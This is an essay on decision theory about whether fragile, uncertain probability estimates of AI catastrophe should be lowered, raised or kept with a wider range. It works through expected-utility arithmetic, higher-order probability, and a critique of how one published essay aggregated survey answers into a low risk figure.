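# Whether a fragile probability of catastrophe should be lowered or only held with wider uncertainty

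## Fragile and robust probabilities, and what is in dispute

A probability is fragile when the person who holds it expects more evidence or thought to change it a lot. It is robust, or resilient, when they expect it to stay roughly the same. Estimates of catastrophic risk can be either, but most estimates for catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) are fragile. People disagree about how to use a fragile estimate in a decision. Some would act on a lower number, some on a higher one, and some on the original number while acknowledging that it could be far off.

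Two invented catastrophes would each kill a million people, and each has an estimated 5% chance of happening in the coming century. One is a volcanic eruption. Geologists have found traces of forty eruptions of the relevant size at this volcano over 80,000 years, or one every 2,000 years, which works out at just under 5% per century. Finding a forty-first would raise the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. The other is an AI catastrophe. Its 5% comes from an argument about how AI systems might slip out of human control, and the argument's author says that after another week of thinking the figure could as easily be 1% as 9%. Should a funder treat these two estimates alike?

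### The number that enters the decision

Each 5% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. The standard rule for turning credences into choices is to maximize expected utility. For each option, the chooser multiplies the value of every possible outcome by their credence in that outcome and adds up the results. They then pick the option with the highest total.

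Suppose a grant would cut the chance of one of these catastrophes by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%. Because the catastrophe would kill a million people, the grant averts 5,000 deaths in expectation. If the same money would save 3,000 lives for certain through vaccination, a funder who cares only about the number of lives saved would choose the catastrophe grant. The grant is better only if the starting chance is above 3%. At 2%, for example, cutting the chance by a tenth would avert only 2,000 deaths in expectation.

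The effective probability is the single number that the funder multiplies by the stakes. Almost everyone would use 5% for the eruption, but people disagree about which number to use for the AI catastrophe. In this example, the funder gives the money to vaccines if that number is below 3%.

The two cases differ by what statisticians call a mean-preserving spread, which widens a distribution without changing its average. For example, replacing a firm 5% with an even chance of 1% and 9% leaves the average at 5%. An author who thought the estimate more likely to move to 1% than to 9% should already have set it below 5%. By itself, such a spread does not change a one-off choice based on expected utility, so anyone who wants a different effective probability for the AI case needs a further reason. There are several possible reasons, some supporting a higher probability and others a lower one.

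### Resilience, from Keynes to Lewis

In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes separated the balance of the evidence from the amount of it. The balance determines the probability. He called the amount weight, and held that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. He illustrated this with two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing white is one half for both, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn. Keynes doubted that the distinction mattered much in practice. He thought it plausible that weight should affect decisions, but found it hard to think of a clear example, beyond the observation that when we know little and could learn more, the best course is often to learn more.

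Later writers have questioned whether weight always rises with new evidence. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*, recounts Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence can reveal that one's earlier evidence was less complete than one thought. This could easily happen to the person making the AI argument, who might spend the week discovering a whole class of considerations that the argument had left out.

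The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, used a related idea, the degree to which a probability resists change in the face of new information. This is closer to what a funder wants to know, since it concerns how the probability might change. The philosopher Amanda Askell's talk *The Moral Value of Information* (2017) explains the idea with two coins. One has never been tested, and the other has landed heads about half the time in a million flips. The right credence in heads is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads five times in a row, someone who began by treating every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely should raise their credence in heads to 86% for that coin, but by less than a thousandth of a percentage point for the well-tested one. Askell suspects that people so often refuse to put a number on things because they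 expect the number they have in mind to look wrong as soon as they learn a little more.

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends giving the number anyway and saying how far it might move. In the AI case, the estimate would read something like "5%, but I'd expect another week's work to shift it by about four points, up or down". The expected shift addresses the worry about false precision, and the number keeps information that would be lost in a vaguer phrase such as "fairly unlikely", which could mean 5% or 25%. Lewis also cites forecasting research in which rounding people's estimates into a few bands made the estimates less accurate, most of all for the best forecasters.

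Philosophers have not settled how resilience should affect decisions. In a recent doctoral thesis, Donskov argues that a loss of resilience can influence rational decision-making and, much less controversially, that resilience affects how much an inquiry is worth.

### Why AI catastrophe figures tend to be fragile

No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so nobody can count cases as the geologists count eruptions. Records of smaller events are of limited help. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows this with terrorism, where the data are unusually good. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that death tolls followed a regular curve. titotal extended the curve to the whole human population, got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, and advised readers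 not to take it very seriously. The data span about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a very slight bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller. A similar extrapolation for AI would rely on far fewer deaths, and those would come from today's systems, while the worry is about later ones.

Estimates therefore depend mostly on arguments, which tend to be chains of steps. A typical one multiplies the chance that AI systems become capable enough by the chance that they pursue goals nobody intended, then by the chance that people fail to correct them, and so on. Small changes in the factors can change the product a lot. titotal recalls Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. The product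 is 1.6% at 50% per stage, 4.7% at 60% and nearly 12% at 70%, yet few people could say with confidence whether 50%, 60% or 70% is right for any one stage. Silver probably also treated the stages as more independent than they were, since a candidate who gets through one is more likely to get through the next.

The technology keeps changing too. Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems became able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted. The second International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI as "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

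The way a question is asked can greatly change the probability people give. titotal cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates, asked for a percentage, gave a median chance of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. When the institute showed the same people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. The first answer is 600,000 times the second, so most of these respondents cannot have had a settled view for the survey to record.

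AI researchers have thought about the subject more, but they are far from agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered one survey question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. This disagreement suggests that individual researchers' probabilities may be fragile, but it doesn't show that they are, because two researchers could hold probabilities of 1% and 70% for the rest of their lives.

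Kestin and Soares measured how individuals' answers changed, which is more relevant here. They asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question before and after an event of about an hour. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens extinction, and Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 35 changed their answer, 29 of them upward, and the median went from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% changed their answer, compared with a quarter of those who had heard a great deal and two of the ten self-described experts. This is roughly what one would expect if resilience comes from having already considered the arguments. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree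 with the speaker, so the direction of the movement is little evidence of which way a fragile estimate ought to go. The size of the movement is more informative, because an hour was enough to shift more than a third of respondents by at least one band, and most of the bands are 15 or 20 points wide.

### Raw estimates and all-things-considered credences

A stated probability of 5% could be either of two things, and I think much of the disagreement over fragile probabilities comes from confusing them.

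A raw estimate is the output of a model, an argument or a survey before anyone has combined it with other evidence. An all-things-considered credence is the probability a person assigns after weighing all their evidence, including any reasons to doubt the raw estimate.

In an example from Askell's talk, a doctor sees patients who have one of two diseases, equally often, and cannot tell which. Drugs A and B each add ten years of life for patients with one disease and none for patients with the other, so each adds five years on average, and many trials support those figures. Drug C is new, and in its only trial it added a great many years whichever disease the patient had. The doctor knows that most new drugs do nothing or do harm, and so lowers the trial's estimate to six years. The trial result is the raw estimate, and six years is the all-things-considered one. If the doctor then lowers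 the six years because drug C has had only one trial, the doctor counts the same doubt twice.

The 5% for the AI catastrophe is ambiguous in this way. If it is only the product of a chain of judgments, its author still has to consider questions such as how often similar arguments turn out to be wrong and whether the chain leaves out other routes to disaster. The resulting figure could be well below 5% or well above it. If the author has already done all this and arrived at 5%, a further cut for fragility needs its own justification. People who publish such figures seldom say which kind they mean. Survey respondents are asked what probability they put on an outcome, which sounds like a request for their all-things-considered credence, but someone who answers in thirty seconds may give a much rawer number.

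### Lower it, raise it, or leave it and widen the range

The case for lowering the figure starts from the common intuition that an estimate should be penalized when we know little about it. Askell quotes a 2016 blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which imagines someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who also makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Expected value favours the research, and GiveWell objects that nothing in the calculation "penalizes relative ignorance". The essay *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* describes one motive for such a penalty. People often cannot immediately refute a clever conspiracy theory, yet they reasonably bet that a refutation exists. A long speculative argument about AI may deserve some of the same suspicion. The case also has more formal versions, such as shrinkage, which moves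 a noisy estimate toward what one would have believed without it.

Fragility can also be a reason to raise a probability. The argument behind the 5% covers only the routes to catastrophe that its author thought of. Someone who thinks 1% is the most likely figure, but sees a small chance that further study would lead to 50%, has an average estimate above 1%. But ignorance alone is a poor reason for a high probability. For example, titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything about them, and so gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

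Lewis takes the remaining position, that one should leave an all-things-considered probability unchanged and state how wide the range around it is. On this view, someone who must decide immediately should act on their best guess, however fragile, but someone with time should often use it to refine the fragile credences that matter most to the decision, if more thought could improve them. Lewis cites forecasting in support, because quick guesses on unfamiliar political questions still beat chance. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but those questions resolve within a year or so and often have a usable base rate, and the AI question has neither advantage.

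Askell agrees that evidence matters and explains why through the value of information, which is how much better a choice one expects to make by learning something first. Suppose drug C adds either two years or ten, with even odds, and a $5,000 trial would settle which. If the answer is two, the doctor goes back to drug A or B, which adds five years. Patients then gain 7.5 years on average, against six without the trial. The trial is worth paying for because the evidence for drug C is thin, and this is true without any change to the six-year estimate.

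"Widen the range" can mean something more radical than Lewis intends. Some philosophers, including Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen, have explored replacing the single credence with a set of credences. If a funder's set ran from 1% to 9%, it would include values on both sides of the 3% threshold, and under the decision rule Mogensen discusses, the funder would have no preference between the AI grant and the vaccines. Lewis objects that one outlying credence can then prevent any comparison, even when the funder finds it much less plausible than the rest.

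Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would keep such figures out of government decisions altogether. A funder who follows that advice still has to fund one programme or the other, and if they choose the vaccines, they make the same choice they would have made with an effective probability below 3%.

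## Why spread around a fixed mean does not change a one-off choice

For someone who maximizes expected utility, a mean-preserving spread makes no difference to a one-off choice, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. A safeguard costs c and removes a share r of the risk. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r)pL, and the chooser has also paid c. The safeguard's net value is the difference:

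rpL − c

The net value, rpL − c, is linear in p because r, L and c are constants. A chooser who is unsure of p has to average the net value over the values p might take, weighting each by its probability. That average is rL times the mean of p, minus c, so no other feature of the distribution affects it.

In the funder's choice, L is a million lives, r is a tenth, and c is the 3,000 lives that the vaccines would have saved. At a firm 5%, the grant averts 5,000 deaths, 2,000 more than the vaccines. The AI estimate has an even chance of being 1% or 9%. At 1%, the grant averts 1,000 deaths, 2,000 fewer than the vaccines, and at 9% it averts 9,000, which is 6,000 more. The average of −2,000 and 6,000 is 2,000, the same as at a firm 5%. The funder has an even chance of learning next week that the vaccines were the better choice, but the shortfall would then be a third of the grant's advantage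 if the figure turns out to be 9%.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gets the same result by merging the two levels of uncertainty into one. For the AI estimate there are four possibilities:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Further thought would give 1% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| Further thought would give 9% | 4.5% | 45.5% |

The catastrophe column adds up to 5%. The funder's payoff depends on whether the catastrophe happens and how many lives the money saves, so the funder needs only that total.

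The algebra assumes that r, L and c do not depend on p. If the safeguard tended to fail in just the cases where the risk was high, r would vary with p and the expected payoff would no longer be linear in p. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Mosleh and Bier, 1996) makes the general point that uncertainty about a probability can matter to a decision when the expected payoff is not linear in that probability.

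### Howard's argument for the mean

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Ronald Howard (1988) uses the failure of nuclear power plants to explain what being uncertain about a probability could mean. He argues that one is uncertain about a "definitive number", which one would adopt as one's probability if one knew it. For the AI estimate, the definitive number is either 1% or 9%. If the author learned that it was 9%, their credence in the catastrophe would become 9%, by definition. Until then, consistency requires their credence to be the weighted average of the two, which is half of 1% plus half of 9%, or 5%.

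Howard rejects some analysts' suggestion to use the median of the distribution, both for the probability itself and for any decision that someone must make without more information. The median can stay the same when the highest values double, even though the event has become more likely.

The argument applies to a single occurrence; when the event can repeat, the spread matters. Suppose two reactors of the same design share an unknown chance p of failing, equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and fail independently given p. The probability that both fail is the average of 0.01% and 0.81%, or 0.41%. If p were known to be 5%, that probability would be 0.25%. If one reactor does fail, the credence that the other will fail should rise from 5% to 8.2%, because the failure is evidence that p is 9%. In Howard's own numerical example, the failure of one plant likewise significantly raises the probability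 that a second will fail. In general, the probability of a given number of failures among n plants depends on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. The probability of a catastrophe that can happen only once depends only on the average of p.

### Today's credence is the average of later ones

The fragile 5% in these examples equals the average of the values it might be revised to. Any credence must meet this condition if its holder expects to revise it by sound reasoning.

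The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, borrows a medical case that shows how it works. A patient arrives at a specialist clinic where 10% of referred patients have gastric cancer, and the specialist has not yet asked any questions. Suppose the answers will leave the chance of cancer at either 1% or 30%. If q is the chance of ending at 1%, the law of total probability gives

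10% = q × 1% + (1 − q) × 30%

and q works out at 20/29, or about 69%. The specialist should think the figure more than twice as likely to fall as to rise. Yet 10% is still the right figure now, because the likely fall is nine points and the unlikely rise is twenty. "I'll probably end up lower" is therefore no reason to go lower today.

Kyburg gives the usual argument for obeying the rule, which is that anyone who breaks it is committed to betting against themselves. Suppose the specialist cut the figure to 5% in advance while still expecting later figures to average 10%. They would then think $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the patient has cancer. If they sold the ticket at that price, they would expect to pay $10 on average to buy it back after the questions.

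The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* shows how the rule can be broken, using the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. If an accused woman fled, the court took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, the court also held it against her, saying the devil had detained her. A court that counts flight as evidence of guilt has to count staying as at least some evidence of innocence. Likewise, someone who would raise their credence in an AI catastrophe after seeing a model misbehave in a test has to lower it, perhaps only slightly, if the model behaves well.

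In a 2023 essay about how people change their minds on AI risk, Joe Carlsmith uses the rule to show that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. For instance, if someone at 1% saw a 60% chance of moving to 2%, their expected future credence would be at least 1.2%, which is above their current 1%. Carlsmith is addressing people who dismiss the risk but might well be alarmed by a much more capable system. If they can foresee being alarmed, they should already be somewhat worried.

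Carlsmith also points out that the rule allows people to predict whether their credence will rise or fall, although it is often misread as forbidding this. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will match human abilities by some date, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Ignoring other routes, their credence in catastrophe is 6%. There is a 60% chance that it will rise to 10% and a 40% chance that it will drop to zero. They therefore expect to become more worried, but 6% is not too low, because it is the weighted average of the two outcomes.

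The rule does not apply to changes of mind that one expects to be unsound. Most of the people who changed their answers at the Harvard event raised them. Someone who had known this in advance would have had reason to raise their own answer beforehand only if they expected the event to bring them closer to the truth.

It is less clear whether the rule covers fragility that comes from not having thought enough. In standard probability theory, an ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from the evidence, so they would learn nothing from another week of thought. Mosleh and Bier distinguish uncertainty about the events on which a probability depends from what they call cognitive imprecision, and find that only the former appears consistent with the axioms. Much of the fragility in AI estimates looks like cognitive imprecision. Pearl suggests treating a person's act of working out a probability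 as an event with an uncertain result. Someone making the AI argument can then ask what their figure is likely to be next week, and the point about betting still applies. If they hold 5% but expect next week's figure to average 3%, they are willing to pay more for a bet than they expect to sell it for. That is a good reason to move to 3% now, though it is not a theorem about ideal reasoners.

### Doubts about doubts

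Some theorists, including the statistician Bruno de Finetti, have argued that it makes no sense to be uncertain about one's own probability. As Pearl describes the difficulty, probabilities apply to claims that someone could in principle check. Nobody can check whether the probability of a catastrophe "really was" 5%, because once we know whether it happened, the probability is either one or zero.

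Pearl answers this with another idea from de Finetti, that being unsure of a probability means knowing of other facts that may well hold and would change it. In Pearl's example, a coin from an unscrupulous gambler's basement has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being biased to land heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of being biased to land heads 40% of the time. These are ordinary probabilities of claims about the coin, and together they give a 50% chance of heads. The 1% and 9% in the AI case can be read the same way, if they depend on something like whether people could detect a system that was working against them. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) makes the same point in terms of modern probability theory, where higher-order probabilities are conditional expectations that the original model already determines.

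This reading makes the spread depend on which facts one has in mind. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that rings if and only if an ordinary coin lands heads. Once we know whether the bell rang, the probability of heads is either zero or one, so counting the bell as a relevant fact gives the widest possible spread. Yet hardly anyone would feel less sure of the 50% on hearing about the bell. Pearl concludes that the relevant facts are the event's causes and rival explanations of the evidence, but not the event's consequences. The mean is 50% whether or not the bell is counted. Two people with identical credences about the world could report quite different ranges around 5% only because they imagined learning different facts.

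*An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2011) argues that a probability can be definite even if the doubts about it never end. The paper responds to an objection that would also apply here: if the 5% is uncertain, so are the weights on 1% and 9%, and so are any weights on those weights, without end. David Hume argued in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that each new doubt must weaken the original belief, until "at last there remain nothing of the original probability". The paper finds later versions of the objection in the work of the statistician Leonard Savage and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher.

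*Till at last there remain nothing* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2018) identifies the mistake in Hume's argument, at least as most formal reconstructions present it. In its example, a mathematician named Maurice adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. He doubts his arithmetic, then doubts his assessment of his arithmetic, and so on. If each doubt multiplies his confidence by 0.9, it falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.73 and eventually towards zero. But multiplying leaves out the chance that the answer is right even though the doubt is justified, as when two errors cancel out. Suppose the answer has a 90% chance of being right if his trust in himself is well placed, and 50% if it isn't. Then the second step gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is 0.86. The next gives 0.844, and each further doubt lowers his confidence by less than the one before, so it converges to five-sixths.

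A funder who says "I'm only half sure of this argument, so its 5% is really 2.5%" makes the same mistake. Halving the probability would be correct only if a catastrophe were impossible whenever the argument failed.

*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) puts the worry differently, asking why the weights should be certain when the probabilities are not, given that a small error in a weight can also change a decision. They needn't be certain. If the weight on 9% is as likely to be 30% as 70%, the mean is still 5%. The funder can also check how far off the weights would have to be to change the decision. The grant stops being the better choice only when the weight on 9% drops below a quarter. However, a person who cannot put even rough weights on the possibilities has no mean to use, so the algebra does not determine what they should do. The philosophers who replace a single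 credence with a set are in the same position.

### The humble cosmologist

People who distrust averaging sometimes tell a story about a humble cosmologist. A journalist asks him for the probability that our universe is a computer simulation whose operators will shut it down. He says he has no idea, but when pressed, he spreads his uncertainty evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude. He gives a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, a 1% chance that it lies between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to a 1% chance that it lies between 10% and 100%. The journalist then reports in a headline that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, which is the mean of his distribution. He is appalled, because his median was 10⁻⁵⁰.

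The journalist's arithmetic is right. The mean of that distribution is 0.43%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the top band. But suppose the cosmologist has five minutes to decide whether to switch on a device that would permanently remove the shutdown risk but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. He should switch it on if he goes by the mean, but most people would think he was mad to do so. The story suggests that averaging lets wild scenarios dominate a decision just because nobody can disprove them.

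The worst scenarios can supply most of a mean. In the funder's AI estimate, the 9% branch rightly contributes 4.5 of the five percentage points, because nine-tenths of the expected deaths are in that branch. The cosmologist's mistake was giving 1% to the top band. A 1% chance that the danger lies between 10% and 100%, spread in the way he described, contributes 0.39 percentage points to his mean, nearly four times the risk from the device, so if he finds the device absurd, he doesn't believe the 1%.

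He meant the distribution to express ignorance, but it doesn't do that either. Whether he should turn the device on depends on the lower limit, and he chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for no particular reason. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the same even spread, the mean would be about 1 in 2,300 and he should leave the device off. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the mean would be about 1 in 23.

According to Kyburg, Savage saw only one use for feeling surer of some probabilities than others. When a person's probabilities conflict, they should keep the ones they feel sure of and give up the ones they don't. The cosmologist feels sure that a shutdown is far less likely than 1 in 230, and he made up the bands on the spot, so he should give up the bands. His credence then falls because he has corrected it. Savage's advice gives him no reason to lower a credence that he has already thought through.

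*x risk agnosticism* draws a more worried conclusion from vagueness about the odds. It argues that society should put some resources into investigating and reducing the risk of a global disaster unless we can rule one out with extreme confidence, perhaps to below one in a million. This resembles the journalist's reasoning, and its strength depends on why the high-risk possibilities were given their weight. Someone who puts 1% on a dangerous scenario because they find a specific argument somewhat convincing has a reason for that figure, and the mean should reflect it, but someone who puts 1% there only because they couldn't exclude the scenario should reconsider the figure. Most people who give figures like 5% for AI catastrophe can at least point to a specific argument, unlike the cosmologist.

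### Known and unknown odds

Many people also prefer odds they know. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018) recounts Daniel Ellsberg's observation that, with two urns like Keynes's, people tend to bet on the urn with the known half-and-half mix both when black wins and when white wins. No single probability fits both choices, since black and white from the unknown urn would each have to be less likely than one half. Anyone who finds these choices reasonable needs a decision rule other than expected utility. One popular rule gives the chooser a set of probabilities and ranks each option by its worst expected result across the set. This rule replaces expected utility rather than supplying a lower probability to use in it. Suppose the funder's set runs from 1% to 9%. If the funder compares total deaths, both options look worst at 9%. Choosing the vaccines then leaves 90,000 expected deaths,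 all from the catastrophe. Choosing the grant leaves 84,000, of which 81,000 are from the catastrophe and 3,000 are people the vaccines would have saved, so the grant wins. If the funder compares lives saved, the grant looks worst at 1%, where it saves 1,000 against the vaccines' 3,000, so the vaccines win. With the same set of probabilities, the funder therefore acts on 9% or on 1% depending on whether they count deaths or lives saved. Economists generally regard a dislike of unknown odds as a taste, like a dislike of risk. But Hill warns that under this rule the set reflects both the chooser's beliefs and their taste, so an adviser who gives a funder a range of 1% to 9% may be passing on some of their own caution along with the evidence.

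## How skewed uncertainty separates the mean from the median

Someone who becomes less sure of a 1% estimate often widens it by factors, saying "1%, but it could be ten times higher or ten times lower". Ten times higher adds nine percentage points, while ten times lower subtracts only 0.9, so the mean rises even though the median stays at 1%. By Howard's argument, the mean is the number to act on in a one-off choice, so a wider range can change that choice if it moves the mean, but not if the mean stays fixed.

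### How far the mean moves

Statisticians often describe a range like this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the figure follows a bell curve. Its mean and median obey a simple formula:

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

Here s is the standard deviation of the figure's natural logarithm. Take a person whose median is 1%, and who is 90% sure that more thought would leave them somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. Each end of that range is a factor of ten from the middle, or 2.30 on the natural-log scale. On a bell curve, the ends of a 90% range lie 1.645 standard deviations out, so s is 2.30/1.645, or 1.40. That makes s²/2 equal to 0.98, and the mean comes to about 2.7%. (The curve stretches a little past 100%, which no probability can do, but capping it there only lowers the mean to 2.6%.)

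The correction is small for a fairly firm estimate. With a 90% range of 0.5% to 2%, the mean would be 1.09%. The correction grows quickly as the range widens, because the formula squares s.

There is about a 76% chance that this person will settle on a probability below 2.7%. As in the cancer clinic example, the estimate will probably fall, but that is no reason to act on a lower number today.

If the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, its mean is 5.05%. Another way to summarize the two values is the geometric mean of odds, which averages them on the log-odds scale and converts the result back to a probability. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, and the square root of 999 × 9 is about 95, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 95, or 1.04%.

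Those two summaries would lead the funder to different choices between the catastrophe grant and vaccines. The grant removes a tenth of the risk of a million deaths, so it averts 100 deaths in expectation if the risk is 0.1% and 10,000 if it is 10%. The average is 5,050, well above the 3,000 lives the vaccines would save. A funder who used 1.04% would expect the grant to avert only 1,040 deaths and would buy the vaccines.

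If the lower value were one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean would hardly change, falling from 5.05% to 5%, and the grant would still avert 5,000 deaths in expectation. But the geometric mean of odds would drop to about 1 in 95,000, and at that probability the grant would seem to avert a single death. How low the lower value is barely affects a decision based on average lives saved, though it greatly changes the geometric mean.

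The effect reverses when probabilities are high. If a catastrophe has an even chance of being 90% or 99.9% likely, the mean is 94.95%, which is below the geometric mean of odds, 98.96%. This is the first example with survival and catastrophe swapped. Uncertainty that spreads evenly on the log-odds scale pulls the mean toward 50%, so it raises small probabilities and lowers large ones.

A small figure reported as a median or "typical" value is therefore too low to act on if the range around it is wide. But only medians should be raised for this reason. Someone who reached 1% by asking what odds they would accept on a bet has probably given something close to a mean already, and raising it would count the same uncertainty twice. The range also has to reflect possibilities the person takes seriously, or their mean, like the cosmologist's, will come from a band they made up.

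### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used the gap between the mean and the median to argue that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is about 1.6%, almost ten times lower than most experts think. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a $25,000 third prize, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

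Bates adapted a six-step model from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In that model, catastrophe requires all six steps to happen. Bates took the invention of AGI as given, which removed one step, and added another to separate accidents from deliberate misuse. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk then gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

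| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Systems that do what people intend are much harder to build than tempting ones that don't | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
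| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the overall question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%, but this treats each average as certain. To account for the disagreement among respondents, Bates simulated 5,000 forecasts. Each forecast was the product of six respondents' answers, one for each step, each picked separately at random. About half of the results (51%) were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all 5,000 was 1.6%.

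Bates puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the shape of the distribution, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. The essay explains that the results are low because high and low answers don't cancel when multiplied. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise the product.

That explains well why a typical product is low, but it doesn't make the average product low. Suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of them are far below 25%, but the average of all four is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%.

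### Where the other seventeen points went

The same holds for six steps. When a computer draws each step's probability independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, apart from sampling noise. The simulation therefore cannot lower the mean, however much the respondents disagree.

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of statistic at two stages. The 18.7% is high because Bates averaged the estimates for each step using the geometric mean of odds. The step averages are all above 50%, where this statistic tends to give a higher figure than the arithmetic mean, as in the example with 90% and 99.9%. Bates later multiplied the arithmetic means of the steps instead and got 9.74%, which is as close to the simulation's arithmetic mean of 9.65% as one would expect. The 1.6% is low because Bates used the geometric mean of odds again at the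 end, where most of the values are small.

| What goes into the average | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step separately, then multiplied | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| The 5,000 simulated forecasts | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six steps, multiplied | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

Bates writes in the essay's conclusion that a simple average would be "perhaps around 15%", but the average in the results is 9.65%. Fifteen percent was the central estimate of the Future Fund, the grantmaker whose contest Bates first wrote the essay for, and Bates elsewhere describes the simple average as close to that estimate. The remark in the conclusion seems loose. The right figure for the simulation as Bates ran it is about 9.7%.

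The results in the essay's text are enough for a rough check. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. Anyone who believed the distribution but offered bets at odds implying 1.6% would expect to lose money to people who bet on catastrophe.

When each person's six answers are kept together, the mean is about 17.3% (bottom row of the table). Some of the fall therefore also comes from mixing answers from different people, which removes any link between the steps.

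The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates followed a reader's suggestion to drop the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Bates had already changed answers of 0% to 1%, because a single zero would have made the whole average zero, and argued that people who write 0% must mean "almost certainly not". That argument is sensible, but 1% was an arbitrary replacement, and a smaller number would have produced a lower headline estimate.

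### Why the method worked for aliens

Bates took the method and the title from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilizations, yet we see none. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. They tend to use a single best guess for each.

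A toy example in the paper shows how using single values for uncertain factors can mislead. Nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations is 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues let each factor vary over its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

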